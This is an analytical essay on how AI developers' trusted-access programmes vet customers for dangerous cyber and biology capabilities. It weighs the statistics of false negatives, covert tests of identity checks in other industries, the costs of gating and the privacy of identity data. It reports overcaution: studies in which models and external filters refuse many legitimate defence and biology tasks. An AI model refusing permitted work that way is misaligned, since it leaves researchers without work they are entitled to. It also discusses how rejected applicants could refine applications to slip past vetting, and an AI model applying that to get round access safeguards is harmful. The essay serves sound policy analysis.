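It also matters whether the rate counts applications or people. A scheme can reject 95% of hostile applications and still admit far more than 5% of hostile people, because rejected applicants can apply again.

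A rate measured at approval leaves out people who later steal or buy an account, and customers who turn hostile later. A claim about a whole year should count every hostile person who has access at any point in that year, however they got it.

Finally, the claim needs a confidence level. "At most 5%, with 95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above 5%, the test would have had less than a 5% chance of producing a result at least this good.

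A full claim might read, "With 95% confidence, at most one in ten people with $30,000 and six months to spend and no government help can get Defense Access, however often they apply." A reviewer can test this claim, though it is clumsier than a bare "95%".

### Why caught frauds don't give the rate

A developer can count the hostile applicants it caught, but its false-negative rate also depends on how many it missed. A developer that caught 19 last year had a false-negative rate of 5% if it missed one, 50% if it missed 19 and 90% if it missed 171. Catching more this year could mean that the checks improved or that there were more hostile applicants.

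Auditing approved customers won't find the missing number either, because hostile customers are so rare. The example programme approves about 19,580 people a year, one of them hostile. Even if staff investigated 1,000 of them at random and never missed a hostile customer, they would have only about a 5% chance of finding that one.

Ecologists estimate how many fish a lake holds by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next catch. A developer could try something similar with two checks that don't share results. If document software flags 12 hostile applicants and human vetters flag 10, with eight flagged by both, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8, or 15. Together the checks caught 14, so they probably missed one. But the estimate assumes that fooling the software makes an applicant no more likely to fool the vetters. Someone with a genuine passport and a real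 job will probably fool both, so the estimate will be too low. Staff would also have to work out which rejected applicants were really hostile, and most of them are honest.

A more direct method is to send in test applicants who pose as hostile customers. The developer or an outside tester knows how many there were, so they can count every one that gets through.

### What repeated applications do to the rate

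If each application has a chance β of getting through, and the applications are independent, the chance that at least one of n gets through is

1 − (1 − β)ⁿ

Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days and aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days. At that pace, an applicant who keeps being rejected could apply ten times in about 12 weeks and about 40 times in a year.

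| Chance per application | Chance of getting in within ten applications | Chance within 40 applications |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 87% |
| 1% | 10% | 33% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 18% |

If 40% of hostile applicants got through, the example programme would admit about eight a year instead of one, and the tier would add one successful attack every seven years instead of one every 56. To keep the share who get through within ten tries at 5%, the developer could accept no more than about 0.5% of hostile applications.

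Treating the applications as independent can overstate the risk, because applicants differ in ways that persist from one try to the next. Suppose the 5% rate arises because one hostile applicant in 20 has papers that always pass, while the other 19 have papers that never do. Then one in 20 gets in, even if each applies ten times.

Learning from refusals has the opposite effect. If an applicant starts with a 5% chance and improves it by five percentage points after each refusal, he has a 42% chance of getting in within four tries and a 97% chance within ten. Anthropic advises rejected applicants to reapply if they can provide stronger evidence, and to check that they chose the right type of verification, business or individual. This advice is useful to honest penetration testers, but dishonest applicants can also use it to fix their applications. Anthropic accepts only one application per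 organisation, though someone with several shell companies could submit one for each.

Learning from earlier attempts probably matters more for skilled applicants with time and money, while persistent differences between applicants matter more for amateurs, who have only one passport and one cover story. A single correction for repeated attempts would therefore be too harsh for one group and too lenient for the other.

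What happens after a refusal also affects the rate per person. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay on keeping dangerous genetic material from people who might misuse it, describes a model in which a refused buyer tries again unless he gives up or the police stop him. A simplified version for one AI developer needs only two numbers. If β is the chance that an application gets through and q is the chance that a refused applicant stops for good, his chance of ever getting in is

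β / (β + q − βq)

With β at 5% and q at 20%, a hostile applicant has a 21% chance of eventually getting through, so about four of the 20 would succeed. Raising q to 50% cuts the chance to under 10%, slightly better than the 11% from halving β. The developer could raise q by making people wait longer to reapply, giving fewer reasons for refusals or reporting obvious forgeries to the police. But most of the people it refuses are honest, and the first two measures would hurt them too.

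### A red team for the identity checks

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues includes a separate red team for the identity checks, which runs a test called a "ban evaluation". If the team that attacks the model also had to test these checks, it would spend less time looking for jailbreaks because it would have to keep replacing banned accounts.

Clymer and colleagues try to ensure that testers want to succeed. Testers get a bonus for succeeding and hold no shares in the developer, since a shareholder might want the safeguards to pass. The developer drops contractors who do much worse than their peers. Testers may use whatever a real novice could, including a cash budget and black markets.

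The test estimates how long a ban delays somebody, but a developer running a trusted-access programme needs to know how many hostile people it approves. The same red team could measure this if each tester applied with a cover story and the developer recorded who was approved. The staff who vet applications shouldn't know which ones are tests, or they will check those more carefully than usual.

Experts adjust the test result for illegal methods, such as applying with a stolen passport, and for a capable adversary this adjustment could matter more than the test itself. If testers who stay within the law fail every time, but an expert thinks a good forged passport would work one time in ten, the developer's estimate for a criminal should be at least one in ten. That number is the expert's opinion, but a developer can replace part of it with measurements, such as the Department of Homeland Security's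 error rates for document checks, if it uses one of the systems the department tested.

Clymer and colleagues think a developer needs to run this evaluation only once for each set of checks. That seems too optimistic, because forgers adjust their documents until they pass. A result from January may be wrong by December even if the checks haven't changed.

### How many test applications are enough

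Suppose testers submit 59 hostile applications and the developer rejects all of them. If the true false-negative rate were 5%, the chance of such a clean result would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. The developer can therefore claim a rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence. To claim at most 1%, it needs 299 rejections in a row. Each miss raises the number of tests required:

| Test applications that got through | Tests needed to claim "at most 5%" | Tests needed to claim "at most 1%" |
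|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

A developer whose checks meet the target can easily fail to prove it. If the true rate is 2%, the chance that the checks stop all 59 test attempts is only about 30%. The developer should therefore run a larger test that allows a few attempts to get through, and fix its size in advance. If it keeps testing until it gets a passing result, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

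These sample sizes assume that the tests are independent. Submitting the same forged driving licence 59 times mostly tests one forgery. To support a claim about people rather than applications, the developer needs 59 testers who each keep trying for as long as the adversary described in the claim would.

This is practical for a tier like Defense Access, where an individual needs only an identity document and a plausible description of security work. It is much harder for Red Team Access, where a small testing firm needs a registration at least a year old and two certified testers. Testing with 59 fictitious firms would therefore take 118 certified people and a year's preparation. The tiers where admitting a hostile customer could do the most harm are the hardest to test. A developer could instead test each requirement separately, such as by checking how often vetters accept a false client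 reference, but it would then have to assume how the results combine.

### Company agents who didn't ask for identification

Researchers in other fields have sent fictitious customers through checks like these for years. The largest such study is Global Shell Games, by the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman. It tested whether agents who set up companies for a fee obey the international rule that they must identify the real owner.

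*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of two rounds of tests. In 2010–11, researchers posing as consultants emailed almost 3,800 agents in more than 170 countries to ask what setting up a company would cost and which identity documents they would need. They approached each agent twice, at least three months apart, and varied the customer's nationality and story at random. According to the original paper, *Global Shell Games*, some of the fictitious customers resembled money launderers, corrupt officials or people who finance terrorism.

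Of 7,146 approaches, 616 ended with an agent offering a company without asking for any identification. That is about 9% of all approaches but 22% of those that got a reply, because most agents never answered. In the United States, the figures were 9% of approaches and 42% of replies. An AI developer must similarly decide how to count a hostile applicant who gives up when asked for a passport. Counting him as caught lowers the measured false-negative rate, although he may have left to buy a more convincing passport.

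Findley and colleagues also calculate a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of agents a customer would have to approach to find one who asks for nothing. It was about 11 in the first round and ten in the second, which took place in 2020–21. Countries had introduced stricter rules in the decade between the rounds, but agents' behaviour apparently hadn't improved. This comparison is tentative because the two rounds used different lists of agents. It still gives reason to doubt safety cases that cite a developer's written procedures as evidence of what its vetters do.

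The rate itself doesn't apply to AI developers. The study measured whether agents asked for identification, which Anthropic routinely does. It didn't measure whether a fraudster could satisfy the request. A hostile applicant also has fewer providers to try, since only a few developers offer restricted models of this kind.

The study's other main finding, which is more relevant, is that agents treated risky and ordinary customers much the same, even though the rules told them to be more careful with risky ones. A developer could copy the design by submitting pairs of fictitious applications that differ in one warning sign, such as a company that has no connection to the work it describes. If vetters approve both versions equally often, they are ignoring the sign, and its presence in their guidelines is no evidence for the vetting premise.

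### Radioactive material for companies that didn't exist

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has repeatedly tested whether fictitious companies can buy radioactive material that terrorists could use in a dirty bomb. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and most states issue the licences that buyers need.

In 2007, investigators obtained a genuine licence for a business that existed only on paper, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security*. They then altered the licence so that it appeared to allow unlimited quantities of radioactive material. The regulators responded by visiting unknown applicants before giving them a licence.

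GAO tested the visits and published the results in 2016. It set up three companies, leased an empty space for each and did not try to make the spaces look like working businesses. Officials who visited two of the sites learned enough from their questions to refuse a licence. The official at the third site accepted the investigators' assurances, and GAO got its licence.

For the next test, investigators forged licences instead of going to the regulator. They copied images of real licences from the internet and built websites for five shell companies, according to the NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*. Two American vendors sold them a quantity of material that could permanently injure someone who handled it. GAO refused both shipments on delivery. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) also describes a foreign vendor who contacted the state regulator to check the licence,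 although no rule required it and checking could only lose the vendor a sale. The state recognised the forgery and alerted the FBI, which called GAO.

The sellers who shipped had accepted a copy of a document, while the one who caught the fraud had asked the office that had supposedly issued it. This supports Anthropic's preference for evidence it can check in a public registry. But a registry check doesn't help when the entry is genuine, as it was for the 2007 company that existed only on paper. The site visits addressed that problem when the official was sceptical. Anthropic's published requirements don't include a site visit even for Specialized Access, the tier for testing critical infrastructure, so vetters have to rely on documents and public information to judge whether a business is real.

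GAO didn't try to buy larger quantities, because vendors must verify those licences with the regulator. Its test therefore showed how the weaker check fails but didn't cover the stronger one. GAO pointed out that somebody could reach a larger quantity by combining smaller purchases from several vendors. A hostile applicant might likewise use one AI developer's lower tier to confirm that a flaw is real and another company's model to write the exploit, which neither company's own red team would notice.

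### DNA orders under a false name

Companies that make DNA to order may screen both the sequence and the customer, much as an AI developer may check both the request and the user. In late 2023, the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested this screening with the FBI's approval. The group ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. The customer used a false name, had no ties to influenza research and claimed to work for an organisation that does no laboratory experiments, according to Esvelt's testimony to the US Senate, *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences* (2024).

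According to Quillette's opinion article *AI and the Bioweapon Threat* (2026), only one of the two companies that didn't ship noticed a possible hazard and asked for proof that the customer could handle it safely, so the other may not count as a success. A developer that tests its own checks should record why it rejected each test applicant, because someone rejected for a blurry photograph can reapply with a clearer one.

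Belonging to the industry's voluntary screening consortium made little difference. According to DC Journal, 12 of its 13 members were among the companies that shipped.

The 36 shipments may not all have been failures. Esvelt stresses that the companies did nothing illegal, since anyone could lawfully buy the virus's DNA in pieces. IFP says that researchers hotly debated the method of a published study in this field, but that several unpublished tests, designed with industry and government, also found screening inadequate. Employees of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wrote the IFP essay. They report having a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to a shared office without being asked any questions.

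The part of the test most relevant to AI is how the companies vetted the customer. A vetter who looked up the organisation could have seen that it had no laboratory. OpenAI's biology programme requires a research purpose that fits the institution's mission, which on paper would rule out such a customer. A covert test could show whether its vetters would look closely enough. The rate of 36 in 38 probably overstates how often an AI developer would miss a hostile customer, because DNA companies process many cheap orders quickly, while Anthropic allows two weeks for a Red Team application. An AI developer can also withdraw access later, whereas a DNA company can't recall what it has shipped.

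### Insurance for people who didn't exist

GAO's test of the US government's health insurance website is the closest of these to an online identity check. The site matches applicants' details against official records before it approves subsidised insurance. GAO's Seto Bagdoyan described the preliminary results to Congress in December 2025.

*Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (Bagdoyan, 2025) reports that GAO submitted four applications for fictitious people in late 2024, and the health insurance site approved all four. Two applied online. Both failed the identity check at first, as GAO expected, then passed it by sending fictitious documents. The other two applied through insurance brokers, who never asked them for identification. The brokers' software flagged their Social Security numbers, which the government had never issued, but the brokers phoned a call centre and got the applications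 through. One applicant received notice that the site had confirmed their income from documents that GAO had never sent.

For 2025, GAO prepared 20 applications, and the site approved 19. GAO dropped the other when its broker stopped replying. By September, 18 applicants still had insurance. The site had cancelled one policy because the applicant never proved citizenship.

Bagdoyan warns against generalising from these results to all enrolments. They are also a poor guide to how many hostile customers AI developers let through, since a public insurance scheme has strong reasons not to leave a sick person waiting for paperwork. The way the checks failed is more worrying, because AI developers need a similar fallback. The automated check worked, but a fallback meant for honest people with unusual records then let the fictitious applicants through. An AI developer needs one for cases such as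 a researcher whose selfie doesn't match a ten-year-old passport photo, and a test that covers only the normal route would miss any weakness in it. Applicants can reach Anthropic's programme directly, through a cloud provider or through another company's platform, but they all apply in the same portal, which should leave fewer gaps between routes.

The numbers from these studies support conclusions of very different strength. The ranges below are the true rates that fit each result at 95% confidence, if the attempts were a random sample, which they were only roughly:

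| Test | Fictitious customers who got through | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Company agents, 2010–11 | 616 of 7,146 approaches | 8–9% |
| Radioactive material licences, 2016 | 1 of 3 | 1–91% |
| DNA orders, 2023 | 36 of 38 | 82–99% |
| Health insurance, 2025 | 19 of 20 | 75–99.9% |

A few dozen attempts were enough to show that the DNA and insurance checks usually failed. GAO's three licence applications showed that the visits could fail, but not whether they usually did. An AI developer that claims only a small share of hostile customers get through needs a large sample, and only the study of company agents had one, because emails are easy to send.

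### Rates that developers haven't published

No AI developer appears to have published a false-negative rate for its customer checks. Anthropic's description of its Cyber Verification Program covers eligibility, evidence and review times, but not how many hostile applicants it expects to approve. OpenAI describes identity checks, automated monitoring and usage policies for its equivalent program, but doesn't give this figure either. Both companies publish numbers for their classifiers, though, such as Anthropic's claim to stop a known jailbreak in over 99% of cases.

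The developers may have tested their vetting privately. IFP makes a reasonable argument, about DNA companies, for keeping such results quiet. It knows of several tests that haven't been published, partly to avoid revealing weaknesses and partly so that criminals can't tell which companies would let an order through. IFP compares this to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Thefts fell sharply in cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars did.

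The argument for keeping criminals uncertain about the checks is weaker when the public is supposed to rely on a developer's claim that misuse risk is low. Uncertainty deters criminals only if they think the checks might work, and a developer could use the same uncertainty to hide checks that don't. In the DNA industry, a 2024 US framework let companies simply attest that they screened orders. Independent tests later found that some companies that claimed to screen did it poorly. IFP wants independent organisations to test companies regularly, with a target of 90% of companies identifying dangerous sequences in realistic tests. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium has a testing programme that looks for differences between companies' screening, according to its *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*.

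GAO wrote two versions of its 2022 report. The public one gave the number of successful purchases and roughly how investigators made them, while a restricted one contained the details that a terrorist could use. An AI developer could similarly publish the kind of adversary tested, the number of testers and how many of them got approved, and show the methods only to a government reviewer. Publishing a total such as "two of 124" would hardly help a forger get approved.

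## What gating costs legitimate researchers and how arguments weigh it

A developer can make its false-negative rate as low as it likes by refusing more people. The cost premise limits this by requiring that the legitimate work lost to gating be worth less than the harm avoided. To support that premise, a developer has to know what happens to the honest people whom its gate delays, refuses or discourages from applying.

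### Blocked work before approval

*Defensive Refusal Bias* analysed 2,390 prompts written by students defending live computer systems against professional attackers at the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. All the requests were legitimate, but three models between them refused 12.2%, counting vague answers without usable detail as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off a system's weak points), 34.3% of those about malware analysis and none about log analysis.

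The models refused 21.8% of the students' prompts that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed the mention from the first group, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Some of that drop may be chance, since a model that refuses a prompt once may answer it the next time. But it would make sense for models to discount such claims, because attackers make them too and the models can't check them. This is a good argument for verification, which makes an honest defender's claim credible.

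The three models date from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to current models, but defenders have made similar complaints about newer ones. *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, who said Fable rejected anything even loosely related to security, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, complained that merely asking for secure code got a user moved to a weaker model. Both were describing Fable 5 in the week of its release, and Anthropic has since opened some security work to all users.

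In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave 61 routine biology tasks, adapted from published research, to 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. One task asked for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which antivenom developers might want. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74%. Wintermute and colleagues don't claim that an ideal assistant would accept every task, since some of the work is dual-use, but journals had already published the methods.

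Another 46 tasks concealed a hazard. In one, a user asks for help producing a protein, and only the attached sequence file shows that the protein is a toxin. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the ones with concealed hazards. Most refusals came from filters that the companies run outside the model. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only another 4%. The filters seem to react to alarming words, so they block a lot of honest research and give little protection against an adversary who words requests carefully.

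One refusal can also stop a long piece of work. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes automated pipelines in which a language model predicts a protein's structure, designs a new protein and tests it in simulation. If the model refuses any step, the pipeline ends, so with a 5% chance of refusal at each step, a ten-step pipeline would finish only about 60% of the time.

Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models the same 141 protein-design prompts and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Some prompts involved dangerous toxins, so not every refusal was a mistake. Grok 4.20 was best at separating risky prompts from benign ones, but it ranked only seventh by how often it refused.

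Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, report much lower refusal rates for benign requests than Wintermute and colleagues. They asked 52 models 144 benign biology questions, and most models answered more than 98% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the fewest, 76.3%. The results probably differ because the two studies used different kinds of requests. BioTIER's benign questions are mostly general, though some touch on dangerous topics, while the routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal resemble a working biologist's analyses.

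These results suggest that the burden falls heavily on a few people. A biology teacher may never be blocked, while a toxin researcher is blocked most days. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, but those could include most of a virologist's queries.

Developers can reduce these burdens without verifying anyone. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it diverted almost all biology queries to a less capable model, and some users' sessions stopped partway through a task, according to Constantin (2026), *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. In August, Anthropic rewrote its classifiers' rules, which cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests. Patients asking about lab results benefited most, while virologists and toxicologists still face the blocks.

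### Waiting, paperwork and exclusion

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, but in October it said Red Team reviews were taking longer because of high demand. It sets no target for Specialized Access. The separate approval for client work takes about another week.

These delays matter little for a test that a firm has planned months ahead. But a hospital that applies on the day of a break-in could wait two days for help, and the attacker may have finished by then. Organisations therefore have to apply before they need access, and those without security staff are probably the least likely to think of doing so.

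Nobody appears to have published data on how often approved customers are still blocked from permitted work. The benchmarks above show what people lose without approval, but not how much of it they recover with approval.

The paperwork is easier for large organisations, because they already have most of it. A bank can send Anthropic the cybersecurity section of its annual report. A new testing firm may have to wait until it has been registered long enough to qualify, and a skilled tester who works alone can't supply the two certified testers that Anthropic asks of small firms.

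Some legitimate researchers can't apply for Red Team Access because it is only for organisations. Suppose that a student with no employer or laboratory has found real flaws in widely used software, reported them to the developers, and been credited in the CVE catalogue. She can apply for Defense Access and use Mythos to confirm that a flaw is real. Her CVE credit would help a firm's application for Red Team Access, but she can't apply as an individual. She could register a company to become eligible, but an attacker could do the same.

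In biology, the bias towards established institutions that Carter and Butchello describe particularly disadvantages researchers in the Global South. A scientist at a two-year-old laboratory in Malawi may do the same work as one at Oxford but have much less to show a vetter. Gating also burdens developers of biology tools. A university group that has built a high-risk tool may have no staff to judge applications, and without a shared platform to do this, it might release the tool to everybody or to nobody.

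A government can also exclude people by nationality. In June, US restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 effectively barred anyone who was not a US national (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*). About 100 security leaders asked the government to reverse the decision, arguing that it disarmed defenders while a Chinese company filled the gap with its GLM-5.2 model (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). Both models came back within weeks, probably too soon for anyone to measure the damage to defence.

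### Who gets to compete in cybersecurity

A security company may lose customers to a rival with a much stronger model, even if its staff are just as good. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview. By June, Anthropic had extended access to more than 200 companies and governments. Axios points out that selective access also benefits the developers commercially, because they can sell dangerous abilities while keeping them away from criminals.

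Anthropic and OpenAI have both since made access less exclusive. Anthropic's published criteria make favouritism harder but don't guarantee approval, and OpenAI still chooses which organisations get GPT-6 Cyber.

Anthropic also has a conflict of interest, because it sells Claude Security and decides whether companies with competing scanners may build on Mythos. There is no evidence that it has refused a competitor for commercial reasons. But an outsider can't easily tell whether it refused out of caution or self-interest, because it can give misuse risk as the reason in either case.

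An argument that misuse risk is low can succeed even if access is unfair, since a tier limited to Anthropic's friends might be very safe. Unfair access becomes a safety problem if it leaves defenders with worse tools. For example, if three approved vendors supply everyone's security software, a flaw that all three miss will stay open, even though a fourth vendor that was refused access might have found it.

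### Three ways to weigh the cost

Wybitul gives a reason not to weigh these burdens at all. If a developer requires verification only for requests it would otherwise refuse, legitimate users can ignore the offer and be no worse off than before. This is right as long as the developer keeps blocking the same requests. But a developer with a verification scheme may block more for everyone else, because it can tell defenders to apply. The student would then lose access she would have had without the scheme.

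If the costs do need weighing, a misuse argument can treat them in at least three ways.

The simplest way to handle the burden on legitimate researchers is to ignore it as long as risk stays below a fixed threshold. Developers earn money from access, so they have a reason to exaggerate how much good their customers do, and a fixed threshold gives them nothing to gain by exaggerating. But a gate that admits nobody also meets the threshold. The argument doesn't count the harm of refusing a student doing legitimate research, while admitting her adds a very small risk, so a cautious developer will always refuse her.

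A developer can instead adopt every safety measure unless the burden it imposes is out of proportion to the risk it removes. British safety law takes roughly this approach by requiring employers to reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". The developer would have to compare the rule that excludes the student from Red Team Access with a looser one, such as admitting individuals who have CVE credits and limiting them to targets they list in advance. If the looser rule were nearly as safe, the developer would have no good reason to exclude her. However, one student's lost work counts for little against even a small chance of a catastrophe, so the developer would probably still exclude her if it weighed her case alone. It therefore has to add up the losses of everyone the rule excludes.

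The third approach counts net benefit, including the attacks that defenders would have prevented as part of the harm. It weighs people in the way that Linder and colleagues propose weighing single requests. Suppose the student would use the unblocked model to find flaws before criminals do, preventing one successful attack every 50 years, or 0.02 a year. In the example programme, each hostile person admitted adds 0.018 successful attacks a year. If the attacks are equally harmful, admitting her offsets admitting one hostile applicant.

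That conclusion is fragile because her 0.02 is even harder to estimate than the risk. Somebody else might have found the same flaws a month later. She might also do most of the same work with Defense Access or another company's model, in which case refusing her would do less harm. A developer that profits from access would also be estimating how much good its own customers do, a conflict of interest that the fixed threshold avoids.

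### The price of a stricter check

Suppose the developer in the example programme tightens its checks, which reduces the false-negative rate from 5% to 1% but raises the false-positive rate from 2% to 10%.

| | Current checks | Stricter checks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile applicants stopped | 19 | 19.8 | 0.8 more |
| Legitimate applicants refused | about 400 | about 2,000 | about 1,600 more |
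| Refusals per hostile applicant stopped | 21 | 101 | about 2,000 for each extra one |

A developer that reports only the average in the last row, 101 legitimate people refused for each hostile applicant stopped, would make the stricter checks look much better than they are. The current checks refuse 21 legitimate people for each hostile applicant they stop, and the stricter checks refuse about 2,000 more for each additional hostile applicant they stop.

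Stopping 0.8 more hostile applicants prevents 0.8 × 0.018, or 0.0144, successful attacks a year, which is about one every 69 years. Dividing the 1,600 extra refusals by 0.0144 gives about 111,000 refusals for each attack prevented. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage an attack does:

| Damage from one successful attack | Stricter checks pay off if each extra refusal costs less than |
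|---|---|
| $10 million | $90 |
| $1 billion | $9,000 |
| $1 trillion | $9 million |

A penetration tester who can't get help with her work for a year probably loses more than $90, so the stricter checks look wasteful if the likely attack is an ordinary data theft. If the likely attack is a pandemic, the developer should accept that some legitimate researchers will be refused, because hardly anyone's lost work is worth $9 million. A developer would therefore be right to run much stricter checks for pathogen research than for most security work. These figures depend on the invented numbers behind the 0.018, and real chances of success would differ between the two fields.

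The calculation changes if losing defenders' work also reduces safety. If one of the 1,600 extra people refused is like the student, refusing her would allow an extra 0.02 attacks a year, more than the 0.0144 that the stricter checks prevent. The stricter programme would then be worse for safety as well as for researchers. An independent student is also more likely to be refused than an employee of a large security firm, because stricter checks mostly refuse people with little paperwork.

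The case for stricter checks is weaker still if refused applicants can use another company's model. If that model gives them a 2% chance of success, the stricter checks prevent only 0.008 attacks a year.

For catastrophic harms, a fixed threshold still seems the better test, because the benefits of access are too uncertain to weigh against a small chance of millions of deaths. Below that threshold, net benefit is the better test, as long as someone other than the developer checks the estimates. Using both would probably give the student access to most security work but keep an unknown virologist from the most dangerous material.

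### Sponsorship, appeals and finer categories

Sponsorship would let someone who knows an applicant vouch for her if she has no institution. The maintainers of the software in which the student found flaws could sponsor her, since they have read her reports and know she disclosed the flaws responsibly. Carter and Butchello suggest a similar arrangement for biology tools, in which membership of a research community with a common funder or purpose would support a user's claim to legitimacy.

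But the maintainers know her work much better than her intentions. If sponsors lose their own access when somebody they vouched for misuses the model, they will mostly vouch for friends, since a volunteer maintainer has little to gain from taking that risk for a stranger. A newcomer with no contacts would still be excluded. Dishonest sponsors might also sell their approval, as some people already sell verified accounts.

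An appeal could correct a mistaken refusal. Anthropic lets refused applicants reapply, but its published rules don't describe an appeal to a different reviewer. The workload seems manageable. If all 419 people the example programme refuses each year appealed, and each case took two hours, the work would take one person about half a year.

The larger drawback is that hostile applicants can appeal too. Suppose the reviewer reverses three quarters of the mistaken refusals but is fooled by one hostile applicant in ten. The programme would admit about 300 more honest people and two more hostile ones, roughly tripling the number of hostile customers. If a successful attack does $10 million of damage, appeals are worthwhile as long as access is worth more than about $1,100 to each honest person. If it does $1 billion of damage, access would have to be worth about $114,000 each. Appeals therefore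 suit lower tiers, unless the reviewer has better evidence than the first vetter had. Carter and Butchello would let a checker accept a "reasonable explanation" from somebody who lacks the usual credentials, which is humane, but a competent liar could also provide one.

Fewer people would need approval if capabilities were divided into finer categories. Wybitul proposes breaking a broad topic into parts. Growing a dangerous pathogen, for example, involves obtaining it, cultivating it, purifying it and operating specialised equipment. Experts would judge how often each part serves harmless work, and users would need credentials only for those that rarely do.

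Marshall and colleagues have turned a similar idea into a test. They sort biology into three sets:

- The narrowest covers topics such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens or get past DNA screening. Models would refuse these to everybody except a few specially vetted people who test the safeguards.
- The middle set covers dual-use research such as general methods of engineering viruses. Models would answer verified scientists whose institutions oversee their work.
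- The broadest set covers ordinary biology, including general questions about risky topics. Models would answer everyone.

Some evidence suggests that a developer can sharpen these distinctions. Marshall and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in May and again in July 2026. Its refusal rate on the first two sets rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while it answered almost as many of the benign questions as before. Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.5 became less strict over the same period, so a measurement of the burden gating places on legitimate researchers can be out of date within weeks.

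Finer categories also create more boundaries, and cautious models make most of their mistakes near boundaries. For example, the benign questions that Claude models refused were mostly close to dangerous topics. A hostile user could also collect the harmless parts of a dangerous project and assemble them. Wybitul would make this harder by requiring credentials for ambiguous material, but concedes that some harmful projects may consist entirely of parts that legitimate researchers need.

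The middle set still depends on verification. Marshall and colleagues list credential sharing, uneven institutional oversight and the difficulty of verifying intent among the unsolved problems. Another problem is that some countries don't issue the certificates Wybitul's scheme would require for the riskiest material. He suggests that developers approve researchers there by hand until they can agree on an alternative with regional authorities. The scientist in Malawi would then depend on a vetter's judgement again, but for fewer of her questions.

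## Identity documents or privacy-preserving credentials

Verification also has a drawback for the customers who pass it, because they have to leave a copy of their identity documents with someone. Cryptographers have worked out how a person could prove to a service that she is real and has only one account, without showing that service a document. A developer that adopted this method would keep only some of the benefits of verification.

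### What customers hand over now

Individuals who verify with Anthropic send their photo ID and any selfie to Persona, which holds the images. Anthropic says its staff can open the records on Persona's platform when needed, such as to review an appeal. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* quotes the privacy policy, which also covers facial geometry templates, the measurements that software uses to recognise a face. If someone steals this data, the customer can't change her face the way she could replace a passport.

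According to The State of AI, Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps the documents but has not said when they will be deleted. Roblox, another Persona customer, says it deletes images immediately after processing. *We need to talk about org verification*, a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes terms that give Persona up to three years after a person's last contact to destroy face scans, or longer if the law requires it. The quoted terms don't mention the ID, which the complainant presumes Persona keeps indefinitely.

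Members of Anthropic's security programme also have to accept data retention by default. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models for at least 30 days, and longer for a safety investigation or a legal obligation. A penetration tester's prompts may be more sensitive than her passport, because they can describe unfixed holes in a client's systems. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that, after businesses objected, Anthropic announced a system that will let customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

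### Breaches, legal demands and people who stay away

The largest known theft of identity scans came to light in September 2026. From April until the start of that month, an intruder had access to part of the cloud storage of IDScan.net, a Louisiana company whose technology checks IDs for shops, banks and other businesses. Krebs (2026), in *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms*, reports that a criminal marketplace called Nexus sold the scans, including one of the US defence secretary's driving licence. Nexus advertised more than 153 million licences. Smalley (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*, reports that the database also held ten million identity cards and over three million travel documents.

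The number of victims is uncertain. *IDScan Breach Filing* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that the company's filing lists 13 million people. Some of the difference may come from people whose licences the system scanned more than once, or from victims the company had not yet identified. Krebs found the licences of nearly a dozen friends and relatives on sale, so the theft is not in doubt.

IDScan.net says it learned of the breach on or around the day Krebs reported it, almost five months after the intruder got in. A developer that relies on a vendor could also learn of a breach from a journalist. By default, the company kept every record, and customers on its cheapest plan couldn't change that. An industry analyst who examined 26 vendors found that ten published nothing about how long they keep ID images.

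Some of the stolen scans showed licences under infrared and ultraviolet light, which reveals hidden security features. Experts warned Krebs that forgers could use these images to design fakes that pass automated checks. A breach at one verification company can therefore raise the false-negative rate for every developer that accepts the same documents.

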